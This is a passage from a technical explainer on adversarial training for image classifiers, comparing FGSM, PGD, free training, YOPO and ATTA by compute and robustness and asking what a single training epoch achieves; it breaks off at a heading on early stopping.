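# Single-epoch adversarial training: how much robustness very short training gives, and what it costs

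## What is adversarial training, and why is it expensive?

Adversarial training is a method of making a neural network harder to fool. Ordinary training shows the network examples and adjusts its weights until its answers match the correct labels. In adversarial training, an attack alters each example slightly before each adjustment, in whatever way most raises the network's error, and the network learns from the altered version. The practical form of the method dates from 2014 and has outlasted most rival defences. It is slow because altering each example takes extra computation and because conventional practice goes over the whole training set 100 to 200 times. Each pass is called an epoch, and single-epoch adversarial training makes only one.

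### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took images that a classifier labelled correctly and used numerical optimisation to search for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label. For every network and image they tried, they found a change that a person could hardly see. They named the altered images adversarial examples. In one set of unrelated photographs, the network labelled every altered copy "ostrich". Random noise was much less effective. When they covered handwritten digits in noise so heavy that a person could barely read them, the network still got about half of them right, but it got none of the adversarial digits right, even though the changes to those were far smaller.

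Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed the effect to many small changes adding up. Suppose part of a network computes a weighted sum of n input values, with weights of average size m, and an attacker may change each value by at most ε. The attacker can raise the values with positive weights and lower those with negative weights, so that every change increases the sum, by εmn in total. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. Changing each by 8/255, about 3% of the full brightness range, therefore shifts the sum by about 96 times the average size of a weight, whereas random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out.

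The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make to any input value. Most experiments on short training use CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, each a 32-by-32 photograph from one of ten classes. The usual budget there is 8/255, which means that no colour value may change by more than 8 on the scale from 0 to 255. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, define an adversarial example for a correctly classified input x as a valid image z that lies within distance ε of x and that the network assigns to a different class.

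The budget is an imperfect proxy for whether a person would see the same thing in both images. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) ran a small human study in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* and estimated that about a tenth of the images a strong attack produced at 8/255 no longer fitted their original label. Perfect robustness at this budget is therefore not a sensible target on CIFAR-10.

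### The objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into a single formula, and most later work starts from it. For a finite training set it reads:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{i}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the network with weights θ, $x_i$ is a training example, $y_i$ is its correct label and $\delta_i$ is the change that the attacker adds. The loss ℓ grows as the network's answer gets worse. In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the permitted change that raises the loss most while the network is held fixed. In the outer minimum, training chooses weights that keep the loss low even on these worst cases. Ordinary training uses the same formula with every $\delta_i$ set to zero.

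If a trainer could solve the inner problem exactly, a low loss on an example would guarantee that no permitted change to it could cause a high loss. Exact solutions are feasible only for very small networks, so trainers have to approximate, and the quality of the approximation matters. Mądry and colleagues ran a gradient-based search from 100,000 random starting points around single images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. This suggests that one good search of this kind finds about as much damage as any other would, though there could still be rare, much worse points that gradients fail to reach.

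The outer problem is to adjust the weights to reduce the worst-case loss, but the attacker's best change depends on those same weights. Danskin's theorem gives a way to handle this dependence. Under its conditions, the gradient of the worst-case loss is the ordinary gradient taken at the worst-case input, so the trainer can find the altered example first and then update the weights as if it were ordinary data. These conditions do not strictly hold here, because common network components have kinks and the attack only approximates the maximum. Even so, Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on attacked examples fell steadily during training.

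This procedure takes a lot of compute because it requires rerunning the attack each time an example comes up in training. A perturbation that fooled the network before a weight update may not fool it afterward.

### Two attacks: FGSM and PGD

Both of the standard attacks use the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For each colour value, this gradient tells whether raising the value would raise the loss, and how steeply. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, keeps only the direction and takes one step of the full permitted size:

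$$\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \ell(f_\theta(x), y)\big)$$

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and checks the gradient again before each one. PGD-k, the version with k steps of size α, runs as follows:

1. Start from δ = 0 or, more often, from a random δ within the budget.
2. Run x + δ through the network, compute the loss, and work backwards to its gradient with respect to the input.
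3. Move each component of δ by α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Clip: set any component above ε back to ε, and any component below −ε back to −ε.
5. Return to step 2 until the attack has taken k steps.

Suppose three colour values are 120, 64 and 200, the budget is 8, and the gradient is (0.3, −0.02, −1.4). The signs are (+, −, −), so FGSM returns 128, 56 and 192. The second value moves as far as the third, although its gradient is seventy times smaller. PGD with steps of size 2 might start from a random δ of (5, −7, 1). If the signs there are the same, the first step gives (7, −9, −1), and clipping changes −9 to −8, so the values become 127, 56 and 199. If the second sign has flipped at this new point, the next step gives (9, −6, −3), and clipping changes 9 to 8, so the values become 128, 58 and 197. PGD has partly reversed its change to the second value, which FGSM cannot do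 because it computes the gradient only once.

The difference matters most when the budget is large, because the gradient at the original image then says little about the far edge of the permitted region. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network for handwritten digits on FGSM examples and cut its error under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%, but they tested it with the same one-step attack. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) reports what happens otherwise. Training on one-step examples raised accuracy on one-step attacks to as much as 74%, level with accuracy on clean images, and gave no resistance to attacks with several steps. Mądry and colleagues saw the same on CIFAR-10: networks trained with FGSM at a large budget fitted the narrow set of changes that FGSM produces and had no robustness to PGD. (The sudden form of this failure, in the middle of a run, later got the name catastrophic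 overfitting.)

They therefore trained on PGD. Their CIFAR-10 recipe, which became the field's reference point, used a wide residual network, a budget of 8, and a 7-step attack with step size 2 from a random start.

### What the training buys

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a named attack and budget. In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) measured 95.01% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy under PGD-20 for an ordinary network on CIFAR-10. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained on PGD-7 reached 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20.

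So the defence lowers clean accuracy by about eight points and still fails on more than half of the images, a result its inventors called far from satisfactory. The three robust accuracy figures are all for the same network. Measured robust accuracy is an upper limit that a better attack can lower, so a figure means little unless the attack is named. For that reason, many researchers now report results under AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks that Croce and Hein designed to need no tuning. It mainly guards against gradient masking, which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes as a state in which a network has no useful gradients for an attack to follow, so weak attacks fail even though adversarial examples still exist.

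### Counting the cost

The computation needed for training can be measured in forward-and-backward passes, each of which runs an example through the network to compute the loss, then back to compute gradients. Ordinary training needs one pass per example per epoch to update the weights. As *Exploring Model Robustness with Adaptive Networks and Improved Adversarial Training* (2020) explains, every PGD step needs its own complete pass, so training with PGD-k needs k passes for the attack and one for the update, or k + 1 in total. FGSM training needs 2 passes.

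The count slightly overestimates how much longer adversarial training takes than ordinary training. It predicts a factor of 8 for PGD-7, but Shafahi and colleagues list 5,418 minutes against 780, a factor of about 7. Bartoldson and colleagues put an iteration with a 10-step attack at 9 times an ordinary one, where the count gives 11. A likely reason is that an attack step needs the gradient for the image only and can skip part of the work of a weight update. The count is more accurate for comparing one kind of adversarial training with another. In *Fast Is Better Than Free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) ran PGD-7 and FGSM training on the same network and hardware. An epoch took 104.94 seconds with PGD-7 and 25.36 seconds with FGSM, a ratio of 4.1, where the count gives 4.

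Multiplying by the number of epochs gives the total for each training example. The minutes are those that Wong and colleagues measured.

| Schedule | Passes per epoch | Epochs | Total passes per example | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-7, original long recipe | 8 | 205 | 1,640 | 4,966 |
| PGD-7, short schedule | 8 | 10 | 80 | 17.5 |
| FGSM, short schedule | 2 | 15 | 30 | 6.3 |
| PGD-10, single epoch | 11 | 1 | 11 | – |
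| FGSM, single epoch | 2 | 1 | 2 | – |

The long recipe took nearly three and a half days on one graphics processor, for a data set of thumbnail photographs. Other papers describe similarly long training. *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?* (2024) uses 200 epochs of PGD-10 as its baseline, or 2,200 passes per example. *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2019) reports that, in the worst case, a network takes close to 100 times as long to converge as in ordinary training, with most of that time spent on the attack. Adversarial training on ImageNet, a benchmark of full-sized photographs, required more computing power than most researchers had. Shafahi and colleagues cite two earlier projects that used 53 and 128 graphics processors.

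Training time fell from 4,966 minutes to 17.5, a factor of 284, but the shorter schedule accounts for only part of that. Passes fell from 1,640 to 80, a factor of 20.5. The remaining factor of about 14 comes from faster epochs. Wong and colleagues used a different network from the original and did much of the arithmetic at lower numerical precision, and both changes would speed up ordinary training too. The comparison still shows that far fewer passes can be enough. Wong and colleagues chose the two short schedules because they were the shortest that reached 45% robust accuracy under a PGD attack with 50 steps and ten restarts. The original recipe reached about the same accuracy under a weaker test.

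### Single-step is not single-epoch

Written as a product, the number of passes per example is

$$(k+1) \times E,$$

where k is the number of attack steps and E the number of epochs. A trainer can save on either factor, and the vocabulary of the field tends to blur which one a paper has in mind. "Fast adversarial training" nearly always refers to k. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training*, a survey, separate conventional from fast methods by whether the attack takes several steps or one, and *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) likewise defines the fast methods by their single step. Neither definition mentions the number of epochs.

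*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compares more than twenty fast methods on equal terms, training each for 100 epochs. On CIFAR-10, plain FGSM took 1,996 seconds and PGD took 6,954, so FGSM is fast for a given number of epochs. But 100 epochs of FGSM still require 200 passes per example, two and a half times as many as ten epochs of PGD-7, a "slow" method on a short schedule, and about eighteen times as many as a single epoch of PGD-10. "Single-epoch" specifies only the number of epochs, E, and not the number of attack steps, k. A single epoch of FGSM reduces both and requires 2 passes per example.

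Reducing attack steps and reducing epochs also affect training differently. Using fewer steps makes the attack cruder, but the network still sees each example just as often. Training for fewer epochs can keep the attack strong, but the weights get fewer updates and the network sees each example under fewer different perturbations. Mądry and colleagues saw no point in restarting PGD several times per example during training, because the next epoch would bring a new random start anyway. That reasoning doesn't apply to single-epoch training, since there is no next epoch.

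Training for one epoch saves computation only if the training set stays the same size, because the saving comes from going over the same data fewer times. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks on artificial CIFAR-10 images from generative models and almost always produced enough of them to show each image only once. Their runs on 5 million to 100 million images processed as many examples as 100 to 2,000 ordinary CIFAR-10 epochs. Their best model used 300 million images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. The runs that never repeated an image are technically single-epoch training, but they are among the most computationally demanding adversarial training on this benchmark.

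For language models, *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) likewise divides the compute for adversarial training between model updates and the search for adversarial examples, measuring both in forward and backward passes. In its experiments, the attack grows stronger and the training set larger from round to round, so the share of compute used by each part changes during training.

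The remaining question is which factor a trainer can cut, how far, and how much robustness and clean accuracy would be lost. Wong and colleagues' results suggest that, at least on CIFAR-10, 30 passes can replace 1,640 with little loss of robustness to PGD attacks. Going from 30 passes to 11 or 2 means training for a single epoch, with each example used only once.

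## How can the attack inside training be made cheaper?

The most direct way to reduce the attack's computation is to take fewer PGD steps, but this lowers robustness. *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* reports results for a wide network on CIFAR-10, tested against PGD-20. Training with PGD-10 gave 47.07% robust accuracy in 2,027 minutes, PGD-3 gave 41.38% in 785 minutes, and PGD-1 gave 22.3% in 435 minutes.

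In 2019 and early 2020, four groups found ways to save the same amount of computation with smaller drawbacks. Newer methods have outperformed all four, but much of the later work builds on them.

### Free training

When a network trains on an image, the backward pass computes a gradient for every weight. If the pass continues to the input, it also gives the gradient for the image at little extra cost. PGD training uses only one of the two at a time: the image gradient in the attack steps, the weight gradient in the update. Shafahi and colleagues use both at once. Their "free" training works on mini-batches, the small groups of images (often 128) that a network processes together:

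1. Take the next mini-batch x and keep the perturbation δ left over from the previous one.
2. Run x + δ forward and backward once, and compute the gradients for the weights and for δ.
3. Update the weights.
4. Move each component of δ by the full ε in the direction of its gradient's sign, and clip to the budget.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the mini-batch has had m turns, then return to step 1.

The repetition in step 5 is called minibatch replay. The method depends on it because with m = 1, the network would train only on images with perturbations computed for other images. With m = 8, the first update still uses the leftover perturbation, but by the eighth update, seven steps have fitted δ to the current images. These steps only approximate a PGD-7 attack, because the weights change after each one.

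Shafahi and colleagues divided the number of epochs by m, the number of replays, so that the total work matched ordinary training. On CIFAR-10 with m = 8, training took 785 minutes and gave 46.82% robust accuracy under PGD-20. The PGD-7 network took about seven times as long to train and scored a point lower. Fewer replays gave less robustness (33.92% at m = 2), while more replays lowered clean accuracy, from 91.45% at m = 2 to 83.94% at m = 10. To test whether replaying current images made a network forget earlier ones, they added replay to ordinary training. Even at m = 16, clean accuracy stayed above that of the PGD-7 network.

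Free training compared less favourably with PGD training on ImageNet. At a perturbation budget of 4/255, free training with m = 4 reached 31.8% accuracy under PGD-100. Training on PGD-2 reached 36.3%, and its clean accuracy was about four points higher, but it took roughly three and a half times as long.

### What counts as an epoch of free training

Replay makes the word "epoch" ambiguous. Wong and colleagues count every replay as an epoch, so their 80 epochs of free training at m = 8 are 10 passes over the data, and their 92 epochs on ImageNet at m = 4 are 23 passes. *SORA* (2026), a paper on fast adversarial training, describes a run with m = 8 "for 10 epochs". That could mean 10 passes over the data or 1.25, but 10 is more likely because it matches Wong and colleagues' 80 epochs.

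How much free training appears to save also depends on the method of counting. At m = 8, one pass over the data requires eight forward-and-backward passes per image, as many as PGD-7. In Wong and colleagues' timings, a replay epoch took 13.08 seconds, so eight took almost exactly as long as one epoch of PGD-7. Free training therefore saves no computation per pass over the data. But it makes eight weight updates for each one PGD-7 makes, so it needs fewer passes, about 26 in the original experiments against 205 for PGD-7. With the ten-epoch schedule, however, PGD-7 reached 45% robust accuracy in as few minutes as free training.

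### YOPO: most attack steps in the first layer

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *You Only Propagate Once*, saved work within each attack instead. Write $f_0$ for the first layer of the network. By the chain rule, the gradient that an attack step needs splits into two factors:

$$\nabla_\delta\, \ell = p \cdot \nabla_\delta f_0(x+\delta)$$

Here p is the gradient of the loss with respect to the first layer's output. Computing p takes a full pass through the network, whereas the other factor involves only one layer. YOPO-m-n computes p once and reuses it for several steps:

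1. Choose a starting perturbation for the mini-batch.
2. Run a full forward and backward pass and record p.
3. Hold p fixed and take n attack steps, recomputing only the first-layer factor.
4. Add the weight gradients for the perturbed images to a running sum.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been m rounds, then update the weights once with the sum.

This gives m × n attack steps for about m full passes. Zhang and colleagues justify the method with control theory. They treat training as a game between the weights and the perturbation, and derive an optimality condition in which the perturbation interacts directly only with the first layer's weights. Because p goes out of date as the image changes, the method refreshes it m times. The method is also limited if the first layer is a plain convolution, because the layer's derivative is then constant, so the n steps between refreshes all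 point the same way and amount to one step n times as long.

The experiments support the need to refresh p. YOPO-5-3 and YOPO-3-5 both take 15 attack steps per image, but YOPO-5-3 uses five fresh values of p and YOPO-3-5 uses only three. On a wide network for CIFAR-10, YOPO-5-3 reached 47.98% accuracy under PGD-20, while YOPO-3-5 reached 43.04%.

YOPO-5-3 reached about the same robust accuracy as PGD-10 in 476 minutes instead of 2,713, which is 5.7 times faster. A factor of 2.6 came from training for 40 epochs instead of 105. The remaining factor of about 2.2 came from faster epochs, as expected when YOPO-5-3 uses 5 passes and PGD-10 uses 11.

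Free training is nearly the same as YOPO-m-1, except that YOPO waits until the end of the mini-batch to update the weights. With the same network width and batch size, Shafahi and colleagues got 48.03% robust accuracy from free training, close to the 47.98% for YOPO-5-3.

### ATTA: perturbations carried from epoch to epoch

Ordinary PGD training attacks each image afresh in every epoch. Yet a network changes little from one epoch to the next, so an old perturbation should still do damage. The inventors of ATTA (adversarial training with transferable adversarial examples) tested this on networks from up to three epochs earlier and found that perturbations transferred almost fully, with transfer ratios above 0.93. On CIFAR-10, one attack step per epoch, accumulated over ten epochs, raised the loss as much as a fresh PGD-12 attack. The algorithm is:

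1. Store a copy of every training image with a small random perturbation.
2. When an image comes up, apply the same random crop and flip to the original and to the stored copy.
3. Take one attack step from the stored copy, and clip to the budget around the original.
4. Update the weights on the result.
5. Undo the crop and flip, and store the new perturbation for the next epoch.
6. Every ten epochs, discard all stored perturbations and begin again.

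Removing step 5 lowered robust accuracy under PGD-20 from 50.96% to 42.55%, because the stored perturbations no longer lined up with the images. Step 6 resets them because the weights change so quickly early in training that old perturbations become useless.

With one attack step per epoch, ATTA reached 50.96% robust accuracy in 134 minutes, making it about 15 times faster than PGD-10 and nearly four points more robust. Again, only part of the speedup comes from taking fewer attack steps. ATTA with ten steps per epoch does as much attack work per image as PGD-10 but took 690 minutes instead of 2,027. That factor of 2.9 must come from the 40-epoch schedule or the implementation. Cutting ten steps to one accounts for the remaining factor of 5.1, close to the 5.5 expected from the count.

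The method must also store one perturbation per training image. In *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size*, Huang, Fan and colleagues (2022) shrank the stored perturbations for ImageNet from 224 by 224 pixels to 32 by 32, which reduces the memory needed 49-fold, and enlarged them again when needed.

Liu, Khalil and Khreishah (2020), in *Using Single-Step Adversarial Training to Defend Iterative Adversarial Examples*, similarly spread the steps of an iterative attack over consecutive epochs. Compared with iterative methods on CIFAR-10, this cut training time by up to 76% and lowered test accuracy by less than 3.8%.

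### Random-start FGSM

Free training consists of FGSM steps, and plain FGSM training was known to fail against PGD. Wong and colleagues asked what made the difference. In free training each step starts from a perturbation that is already there, whereas plain FGSM starts from zero. A perturbation left over from other images is hardly a good head start for an attack, so they guessed that any non-zero start would do. Their algorithm is the simplest of the four:

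1. Draw each component of δ uniformly at random between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at x + δ.
3. Move each component of δ by α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. Clip δ to the budget.
5. Update the weights on x + δ.

Tramèr and colleagues had already proposed a random start in 2017, with a smaller random shift and a step half the size. Wong and colleagues ran both recipes ten times on handwritten digits. The older one averaged 34.58% robust accuracy with a standard deviation of 36 points, because some runs worked and others failed completely. The new one averaged 86.21% and varied by less than a point.

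On CIFAR-10 they compared starting points and step sizes at ε = 8/255. Every run used the same network architecture, half-precision arithmetic, and a learning rate that rises and then falls. The FGSM runs lasted 30 epochs, PGD-7 lasted 40, and free training made 12 passes over the data. They tested the networks with a PGD attack with 50 steps and 10 restarts.

| Training attack | Start | Step size α | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
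|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | zero | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| FGSM | previous mini-batch | 8/255 | 86.02% | 42.37% | 12.2 |
| FGSM | random | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| FGSM | random | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| FGSM | random | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| Free, m = 8 | previous mini-batch | 8/255 | 78.38% | 46.18% | 20.9 |
| PGD-7 | – | – | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

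Starting the attack from a random point instead of zero, with no other change, raised robust accuracy from 0% to 44.01%. From a random start, a step of 8/255 carries about half of the colour values to the edge of the budget, and the average value ends up 6/255 from the original in the direction of the attack. A step of 10/255 makes the attack stronger, carrying about five-eighths of the values to the edge and raising the average to 6.9/255. A step of 16/255 carries every value to the edge wherever it started, and so does a step of 8/255 from zero. These were the two settings that collapsed through catastrophic overfitting. Wong and colleagues explain that the network learns to resist only changes at the edge of the budget.

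The safe range of step sizes is narrow. Robust accuracy rose with the step size up to 10/255 but fell to zero above 11/255. The collapse could not be detected from clean accuracy, which was above 85% for both collapsed networks.

### Is one step as effective as PGD?

Wong and colleagues state that FGSM training with a random start is "as effective" as PGD training, but their CIFAR-10 results do not support this. Their best FGSM network reached 46.06% robust accuracy, while their PGD-7 network reached 50.69%, 4.6 points higher with the same architecture and test. The claim seems right only when the FGSM result is compared with older published figures, 45.80% for PGD-7 and 46.33% for free training. Those were measured on a different network and, according to the paper's footnotes, with weaker attacks.

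PGD-7 produced a more robust network than FGSM, but it took more than five times as long and had slightly lower clean accuracy. FGSM was the better choice for reaching 45% robust accuracy in the least training time.

The claim is better supported on handwritten digits, where FGSM reached 88.77% and PGD 89.90% at a budget of 0.3. At a budget of 0.1, Wong and colleagues used an exact method to prove that no permitted change would succeed on 96.8% of test images for FGSM and 96.7% for PGD. On ImageNet, they compared FGSM only with free training. At 4/255, FGSM scored 30.18% and free training 31.08%. PGD-2 had beaten free training by about 4.5 points at that budget, so nearly matching free training still leaves FGSM several points short of PGD.

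Goodwin, Brown and Helus (2020), in *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations*, applied the method to perturbations limited by their overall (Euclidean) size rather than by the change to each value. Training for 150 epochs on CIFAR-10 took 2.9 hours with one attack step and 9.1 hours with seven. The one-step network did better than the seven-step network against small perturbations but worse against large ones.

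Huang and colleagues later retrained networks with all four methods and tested them with AutoAttack, again at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. They used the step sizes recommended in the original papers.

| Training method | Small network: robust accuracy | Hours | Wide network: robust accuracy | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 45.97% | 1.23 | 51.27% | 8.49 |
| Random-start FGSM | 42.95% | 0.22 | 0.00% | 1.67 |
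| ATTA | 42.51% | 0.30 | 46.84% | 1.70 |
| Free | 36.00% | 0.33 | 41.19% | 2.31 |
| YOPO | 33.21% | 0.28 | 40.23% | 1.90 |

Random-start FGSM came within about three points of PGD-10 on the small network in less than a fifth of the time. It collapsed on the wide network, so a random start evidently reduces the risk of collapse but doesn't remove it. Later variants such as N-FGSM change the noise for this reason.

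The low scores for free training call for some caution. Huang and colleagues' small network had 78.37% clean accuracy and 39.02% under a 50-step PGD attack, while Wong and colleagues got 78.38% and 46.18% from a network of similar size in about the same training time. The seven-point gap in robust accuracy between two versions of the same method suggests that implementation and tuning matter about as much as the choice of algorithm. Pan and Yao's benchmark avoids such differences by fixing the architecture and training settings. Free training is still used, for example in *Defense That Attacks* (2025), as a substitute for PGD that needs less compute.

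### Which methods work in a single epoch

The comparisons above all use ten or more passes over the data. Whether a method works in a single pass depends on how it generates its perturbations. PGD, YOPO and random-start FGSM run unchanged in one epoch because they build a complete attack on each mini-batch and reuse nothing from earlier batches.

Free training can also go through the data once, but it then uses each image m times in a row, so the network sees each example once only in a loose sense. If each replay counts as a separate use, a single epoch at m = 8 would cover only an eighth of the training set. Forgetting is also a greater risk, because the network never returns to the early images.

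ATTA loses its main benefit in a single epoch, because training visits each image only once and the attack has no earlier attack to build on. It starts from a little random noise instead. The recommended step for one-step ATTA is also only about half the perturbation budget, since the method relies on later epochs to add to the perturbation. One epoch of ATTA is thus a weaker form of random-start FGSM. Liu and colleagues' method depends on consecutive epochs in the same way.

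For one pass over CIFAR-10 in mini-batches of 128, the work comes to the following:

| Method | Full passes per image | Weight updates in total | Attack steps before the last update on an image |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-7 | 8 | 391 | 7 |
| Free, m = 8 | 8 | 3,128 | 7 |
| YOPO-5-3 | 5 | 391 | 15, from 5 values of p |
| Random-start FGSM | 2 | 391 | 1 |
| ATTA, one step | 2 | 391 | 1, of half size |

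Random-start FGSM needs the least compute of the methods that keep their full attack in a single epoch. But one epoch gives only 391 weight updates, compared with 5,865 in the 15-epoch schedule that Wong and colleagues used to reach 45% robust accuracy.

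## How many passes over the data are needed from scratch?

To find their short CIFAR-10 schedules, Wong and colleagues varied the number of epochs for PGD-7, random-start FGSM and free training, and ran each setting three times. For each method, they chose the shortest training that reached 45% robust accuracy under their 50-step PGD attack.

| Method | Passes over the data | Examples seen | Weight updates | Highest learning rate | Minutes |
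|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-7 | 10 | 500,000 | 3,910 | 0.2 | 17.5 |
| Random-start FGSM | 15 | 750,000 | 5,865 | 0.2 | 6.3 |
| Free, m = 8 | 10 (80 with replays) | 500,000 (4 million with replays) | 31,280 | 0.04 | 17.4 |

FGSM needed 1.5 times as many epochs as PGD-7. Each epoch took about a quarter as long, so the whole training took a little over a third as long.

### Why the learning rate matters

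The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights. A high rate moves them quickly but keeps them jumping around a good solution, so they settle only once the rate is low. Conventional adversarial training on CIFAR-10 holds the rate at 0.1 for about 100 epochs, then divides it by ten, and later by ten again.

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, recorded robust accuracy throughout such runs. It jumped just after the first cut in the learning rate, which suggests that much of the gain comes from letting the weights settle. When they made the cut after 60 epochs instead of 100, the best robust accuracy of a small network fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%, so the 40 extra epochs at the high rate had added less than a percentage point.

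Wong and colleagues took their learning rate schedule from DAWNBench, a competition for training ordinary networks quickly. The learning rate rises linearly from zero to a maximum over the first half of training, then falls back to zero over the second half. Even a very short run therefore includes a phase of large updates, followed by smaller ones that let the weights settle. In ordinary training, this schedule had already cut the epochs needed on CIFAR-10 from hundreds to tens.

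The schedule can shorten training only so much. The average learning rate multiplied by the number of updates gives a rough measure of how far training can move the weights. This product is 391 for the ten epochs of PGD-7, 587 for FGSM and 626 for free training. A single epoch with the same peak rate of 0.2 gives 39. A higher peak could make up the difference, but Wong and colleagues had already set the peak for each method as high as they could without the loss diverging.

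The schedule also explains why a complete one-epoch run differs from the first epoch of a longer one. In a one-epoch run, the learning rate reaches 0.2 after about 196 updates and returns to zero by update 391. In a 30-epoch run with the same peak, the rate reaches just 0.013 by the end of the first epoch, and its average over that epoch is a fifteenth of the one-epoch run's. Under the conventional schedule, the rate stays at 0.1 for the whole first epoch, so the weights move as far as in the one-epoch run but don't get the low-rate updates that would let them settle. The first point on a published learning curve is therefore a poor estimate of what single-epoch training can do, and probably too low.

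Wong and colleagues' results fit the idea that an unfinished long run is worse than a finished short one. They stopped some 30-epoch FGSM runs early because the networks were about to lose their robustness. Judging by the training times, these runs ended after about 19 and 22 epochs, while the learning rate was still above half its peak. The networks scored 38.86% and 40.38%, whereas complete 15-epoch runs reached 45%. The comparison is rough because the stopped runs used a zero start or a very large step.

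### What a single epoch gives

There are few direct measurements of complete one-epoch runs on CIFAR-10. Wong and colleagues plotted robust accuracy against the number of epochs but tabulated only the shortest schedules that reached 45%. Shorter runs fell below that level, so one epoch of PGD-7 or FGSM must give less than 45% under their attack. The lower limit is about 10%, because a network that always predicts the same class is right on a tenth of the test images whatever the attacker does. It is an open question where a single epoch falls between these limits.

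Newer benchmark results do not settle the question. For each of their 100-epoch runs, Pan and Yao reported only the checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) that did best on held-out images. Their project page also has a section comparing progress during training, but curves from 100-epoch runs show the early stages of a long schedule, which have the problem just explained.

The shortest runs with published scores, counted in passes, are on ImageNet. When Wong and colleagues ran free training on their fast ImageNet schedule, it reached 22.18% robust accuracy after five passes and 27.08% after ten, at a budget of 4/255. With its original settings and 23 passes, it reached 31.08%. Robustness was still rising steeply between five and ten passes, so a single pass would probably leave a network well short of what free training can achieve.

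### What more epochs add

Beyond the shortest schedules, the benefit of more epochs depends on the attack used in training. Training with random-start FGSM for 30 epochs instead of 15 raised robust accuracy by about one point, from 45% to 46.06%. Training with PGD-7 for 40 epochs instead of 10 raised it by almost six points, to 50.69%.

Rice and colleagues obtained similar results with FGSM on the same type of network. Fifty epochs with a learning rate that rose and then fell gave 46.8%, and the best checkpoint of a 200-epoch run gave 46.3%, both under a PGD-10 attack. Training on PGD-10 for about 100 epochs gave 53.3%. One-step training on this network seems to reach most of its final robustness within 15 to 30 epochs, while training on a stronger attack keeps improving robustness for longer. Pan and Yao's 100-epoch runs of random-start FGSM did somewhat better, at 48.27% under PGD-50, but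 these runs also used weight averaging and label smoothing, and their scores had a standard deviation of more than five points.

PGD training also gains less from each additional epoch. The network reached 45% in its first ten epochs, gained almost six points over the next thirty, and gained under three over about sixty more. The last figure comes from comparing two experiments. The longer one used a slightly stronger attack in training and a weaker one in testing, so the true gain may be even smaller.

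### Robust overfitting

After a certain point, training for more epochs keeps raising robust accuracy on the training images but lowers it on test images. Rice and colleagues named this robust overfitting.

Their main experiments used the standard recipe of PGD-10 with steps of 2/255, mini-batches of 128 images, and 200 epochs, with the learning rate cut after epochs 100 and 150. They trained this way on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (which has 100 classes), and SVHN (photographed house numbers). For ImageNet, they continued training robust networks that another group had released. They compared the best checkpoint of each run with the average over its last five epochs.

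| Data set | Budget | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10 (wide network) | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 6.7 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 22.8 |

The size of that loss is uncertain because the ImageNet scores fluctuated a great deal from epoch to epoch. On CIFAR-10, the second hundred epochs of a 200-epoch run doubled the computation and reduced robustness by eight points. Clean accuracy rose from 86.1% to 86.6% over the same period, so someone tracking only clean accuracy would have thought training was still helping.

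Unlike catastrophic overfitting, robust overfitting is gradual and also affects training on multi-step attacks. Running a stronger attack on the training images can reveal catastrophic overfitting, but detecting robust overfitting requires attacking images that the network has not trained on.

Rice and colleagues trained networks of many widths, and every one lost robustness between its best and final checkpoints, so network size does not explain the loss. Wider networks were more robust at both checkpoints. The widest, twice as wide as the usual wide network, reached 58.2% at its best checkpoint and 51.2% at its final one.

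On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy began to fall shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, long after a 10- or 15-epoch schedule would have ended. In an SVHN experiment that limited the Euclidean size of the perturbation, it began to fall after the ninth epoch, so a 15-epoch schedule does not rule out robust overfitting.

A single epoch avoids the overfitting that comes from training on the same images repeatedly. Because each mini-batch is new to the network, the robust accuracy measured on it before the weight update also estimates robust accuracy on unseen images, at least under the attack used in training. In later epochs, the same measurement is an overestimate because the network has already trained on the images in the batch.

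### Stopping early

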